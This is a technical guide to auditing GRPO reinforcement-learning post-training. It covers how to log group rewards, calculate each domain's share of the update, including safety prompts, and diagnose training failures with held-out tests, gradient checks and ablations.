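Before any filter runs, the trainer should log each group's prompt ID, domain, number of correct answers k and group size G. It also helps to log the model version that generated the answers, the answers' lengths, and whether the group entered the update and, if not, which rule removed it. Harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them should count as separate domains, because refusing is correct only for the harmful ones.

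The reanalysis in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* was possible because the trainer logged rewards before filtering. It dropped zero-variance groups from the updates but kept them in the log with a flag, so the researchers could still measure how fast each prompt improved. *RL Training Outputs*, which documents a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a file with one record per answer, including its reward, its group and free-form tags that could hold the domain. But groups dropped for constant reward don't belong to any training iteration, and the metrics file reports only their tokens and cost. A developer who uses the option to drop these groups should check that their rewards are saved somewhere.

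Some default metrics are easy to misread. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source trainer, lists the fraction of answers whose group has zero variance, as a single figure for the whole batch, and the standard deviation of rewards. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a monitoring guide for practitioners, calls the standard deviation within groups the most important GRPO metric and identifies it with the logged reward standard deviation. According to the current documentation, however, the trainer computes that logged value over the full batch, not within groups. If the model always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, the batch's standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible, while every group's is zero.

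### What to calculate

For each domain, over a window of perhaps 100 steps, the audit needs the share of groups that are all right, the share that are all wrong, and the domain's share of the total push. With rewards of 1 and 0, a group's push is its standard deviation σ if the trainer divides by σ, and σ² if it doesn't. With the division, the share for domain d is

$$\text{share}_d = \frac{\sum_{j \in d} \sigma_j}{\sum_{j} \sigma_j}, \qquad \sigma_j = \frac{\sqrt{k_j(G_j - k_j)}}{G_j}$$

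where j runs over the logged groups. As Bay and Yearick point out, σ comes from the sampled group alone, so nobody has to estimate the prompt's true success rate first.

With graded rewards, σ can misstate the length of a group's update. Kim and colleagues show that this length is proportional to the sum of the group's positive advantages divided by G, if gradients are roughly alike among the above-average answers and roughly alike among the rest. With rewards of 1 and 0, this quantity equals σ under GRPO and σ² without the division by σ. The difference matters when a judge's scores are nearly tied. For the earlier example of four scores of 0.90 and four of 0.91, σ would imply a tiny update, but under GRPO the quantity is 0.5, the same as for an even split between 0 and 1.

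The developer then compares each domain's share of the push with its share of the intended mix.

### A batch of 100 prompts

Suppose a batch has 60 ordinary prompts that the model solves half the time, 20 hard prompts that it solves 5% of the time, and 20 safety prompts that it answers safely 98% of the time. Each prompt gets a group of eight sampled responses. The table gives expected values.

| | 60 ordinary (p = 0.5) | 20 hard (p = 0.05) | 20 safety (p = 0.98) |
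|---|---|---|---|
| All-right groups | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 85% |
| All-wrong groups | 0.4% | 66% | under 0.1% |
| Number of mixed groups | 59.5 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Average σ, counting ties as zero | 0.464 | 0.117 | 0.050 |
| Share of push, with division | 89.2% | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| Share of push, without division | 91.8% | 5.8% | 2.4% |

Multiplying each average σ by the number of prompts reproduces the fifth row. The products are 27.8, 2.35 and 1.01, which sum to 31.2. Safety prompts make up a fifth of the batch but supply about a thirtieth of the push. Dropping the division slightly lowers the shares of both small domains, so the division is not the main reason those shares are small.

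The batch-wide metrics look healthy even though most of the hard and safety groups carry no signal. The mean reward is 0.51, the standard deviation over all 800 rewards is 0.50, and 31% of groups have zero variance. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, the documentation for a library that trains image generators with GRPO, suggests treating a zero-variance share that stays above 50% as a warning sign. This batch would pass, but the ordinary GRPO run on MATH that Yu and colleagues logged would have failed, because 58.8% of its groups overall had zero variance. The threshold is more useful when applied to each domain separately and read alongside the split between all-right and all-wrong groups.

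A single batch is too small to audit because it contains only three mixed safety groups on average, and about 4% of such batches contain none. Over 100 steps at the same success rates, the expected number of mixed safety groups is about 300, with a standard deviation of 16.

### Changing the shares

A developer who wants hard prompts and safety prompts to count for more can fill a quota of mixed groups for each domain or sample larger groups for very easy and very hard prompts. The table shows both methods for the same batch, with the division and with every group counted equally in the loss.

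| Change | Ordinary | Hard | Safety | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 7.5% | 3.2% | 800 |
| Quota of 60, 20 and 20 mixed groups | 67.1% | 16.7% | 16.2% | about 2,030 |
| Groups of 32 for hard and safety prompts | 83.2% | 11.2% | 5.6% | 1,760 |

The quota multiplies the safety share by five. The share still doesn't reach 20% because most mixed safety groups have seven safe answers and one unsafe one, so their σ is lower than an ordinary group's. Only 15% of safety groups are mixed, so filling the quota takes about 134 of them. The sampler that Ramesh and colleagues built for this purpose draws extra prompts from domains with many ties, but it caps the extra sampling and stops after a fixed number of rounds, so an auditor has to check the log to confirm that the trainer filled the quota.

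Groups of 32 cut the share of all-wrong hard groups from 66% to 19% and the share of all-right safety groups from 85% to 52%. The push rises much less, because a lone failure among 32 answers gives a σ of only 0.17. Without dividing by σ, larger groups hardly change the shares of the push (6.4% for hard prompts and 2.6% for safety). The audit has to use the same averaging rule as the trainer. If the trainer weights every answer equally instead of every group, each group of 32 counts four times as much as a group of eight, and the hard and safety shares rise to 30% and 15% when dividing by σ.

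A quota also amplifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, about a third of the answers it flags on these safety prompts are safe.

### Re-testing a fixed set of prompts

The push measures how strongly training acted on a prompt, but only a separate test can show whether the model improved. The test set should stay fixed and out of training. It needs a random sample from each domain, hard prompts, both kinds of safety prompt, and prompts that the difficulty filter removed. The removed prompts should include easy ones, because a model can start failing prompts that it once always solved.

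With 200 hard prompts and 16 answers to each, the success rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points at a true rate of 5%. A difference between two checkpoints then has to exceed roughly 1.1 points to be distinguishable from sampling noise. The test uses 3,200 rollouts, the same number as four steps with the batch above. If the same number of answers to safety prompts contained no failures, that would suggest a failure rate below about 0.1%, but only for requests like those in the set.

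Average accuracy on the whole set can hide a lack of progress on hard prompts. *DRIVE* sorted 175 programming problems into clusters by starting accuracy and tracked each cluster through training. Problems with medium starting accuracy improved fastest. Developers who copy this method should sort the prompts with one set of answers and measure starting accuracy with another. Otherwise the lowest cluster will seem to improve even if training does nothing, because some of its prompts scored low only by chance.

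### What the push leaves out

Adding up σ assumes that the contrast between right and wrong answers has the same length in every group. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 3 or 7 billion parameters using GRPO, sampling every task equally often, and found large differences in gradient size between tasks. In a mixture of code, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, the squared gradient norm for code was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In a mixture of three mathematics datasets, the squared gradient norm for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others.

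Wu and colleagues then compared gradient norms with the average absolute advantage, which is exactly 2σ for a GRPO group with rewards of 1 and 0. The two rose and fell together within a task, but the same absolute advantage went with very different norms in different tasks. The push is therefore reasonable for comparing easy and hard prompts in one domain, or one domain at two times, but weak for comparing mathematics with safety. If the safety contrasts in the worked batch were 3.9 times as long as the others (the square root of 15), safety's share would be 11% instead of 3%.

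Prompts also affect one another. For a small step of size η, the change in prompt x's success rate is approximately

$$\delta p_x \approx \eta\, \nabla p_x \cdot g_x + \eta \sum_{z \neq x} \nabla p_x \cdot g_z$$

where g_x is the prompt's own contribution to the update and the g_z are those of the other prompts. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) derives a similar split for a prompt's loss and notes that GRPO has no separate control over the second part. That part can raise or lower a safety prompt's success rate even when its group is tied. Contributions that point in opposite directions cancel, so a domain with a large share of the push may change the model little.

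Evidence is mixed on how much training on one domain helps with others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), mathematics, code and science gained a lot from training on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables improved mostly from training on their own data. Training on a mixture matched or beat training on a single domain. But *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that training Qwen3-4B jointly on four domains did worse than training on each separately, by an amount that varied by domain. It links the shortfall to successive updates that partly reverse each other, which an audit of individual batches can't detect.

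Several later steps also change the update. When a batch of rollouts is split into mini-batches, clipping can limit the later updates from that batch. Kim and colleagues, for example, split each batch of 128 prompts into mini-batches of 32. Adam-family optimizers enlarge the effect of a domain that mainly changes parameters the other domains don't. If the trainer averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, short refusals count for less than long solutions. Logging the clipped fraction and the token count by domain shows where these effects might matter.

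### Measuring the gradients directly

A developer can check each domain's push on the model by saving a batch and computing each domain's gradient separately, with the KL penalty and entropy bonus switched off. This takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass, plus memory for the separate gradients. The dot product of two domains' gradients shows whether they reinforce or oppose each other.

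Gradient norms are easy to misread because they don't scale directly with push and they include sampling noise. If every contrast in the worked batch were equally long and all were at right angles, the safety gradient would be 16% as long as the ordinary prompts' gradient, although its push is only 3.6% as large, because 60 unrelated gradients partly average out. Splitting each domain's groups into two random halves and taking the dot product of their average gradients removes the sampling noise on average, leaving the squared length of the domain's expected gradient.

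In Wu and colleagues' runs, code had the largest gradients but among the smallest gains in reward, so a larger gradient doesn't mean that a domain benefits more. When they sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons.

### Training without one domain

The most direct test of a domain's influence is to repeat the run without it. *SCOPE* (2026), a method in which a model trains on tasks it generates itself, did this for four domains on Qwen3-8B. Removing writing lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, by 8.1 points. Removing planning mainly lowered the score on a benchmark of research plans, by 2.9 points. The full mixture beat the best of the four reduced versions by 0.24 points after the first round of training and by 1.55 after the third, so a short test can miss most of the effect.

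Deleting a domain's prompts also changes the rest of the batch, because the trainer either refills it from other domains or averages over fewer groups. A cleaner test keeps sampling the domain's prompts but sets their advantages to zero and leaves the loss denominator unchanged. The log then still shows how the domain's success rate changes when only the other domains train the model, which for safety prompts is a direct measure of the drift.

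### Symptoms and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises, held-out hard prompts stay flat | The gains come from easier prompts | Split the reward by starting success rate and count the mixed hard groups |
| Reward rises on hard training prompts but not on held-out ones | Memorized answers, a shortcut or false rewards | Regrade the rewarded answers with a different kind of verifier |
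| Gradient norm and average σ fall | Mastery, or a collapse into failure | Compare the all-right and all-wrong shares, then re-test the held-out set |
| One domain earns almost no reward from the start | Very hard prompts or a broken answer checker | Grade a sample of zero-reward answers by hand |
| A domain's share of used groups is far below its share of the pool | Ties, or a limit on late or long answers | Count the domain's groups before and after each filter |
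| Safety groups were all right, but held-out safety falls | Drift caused by other domains | Re-test the safety training prompts, then zero the suspected domain's advantages in a short run |
| Hard prompts improve, easy ones get worse | Forgetting | Continue from the same checkpoint with easy prompts added |
| Answers get longer without becoming more accurate | Filler learned from hard prompts, or the length rule | Compare lengths by difficulty and correctness, then change only the length rule |

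Published runs show several of these patterns. Besides the forgetting described earlier, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* found that most of the rise in reward came from problems that were already easy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found that answers grew longer after training on hard problems, partly because of internal features for wordy connecting phrases. Training on easier problems weakened those features.

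A falling σ can accompany progress or failure. Kim and colleagues saw it decline steadily under GRPO as the model mastered more prompts, while von Csefalvay describes its fall toward zero as the most common way for GRPO training to fail. The loss doesn't distinguish the two, because it can be near zero whether the model solves everything or nothing. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends stopping a run only when low entropy, little spread in the rewards and no improvement on held-out prompts occur together. Low entropy alone should trigger only a warning and a saved checkpoint. Verma also advises changing one variable per run and using at least three seeds, and warns that even three may not be enough to establish a difference of two or three points. The same advice applies to the confirming tests in the table that involve more training.
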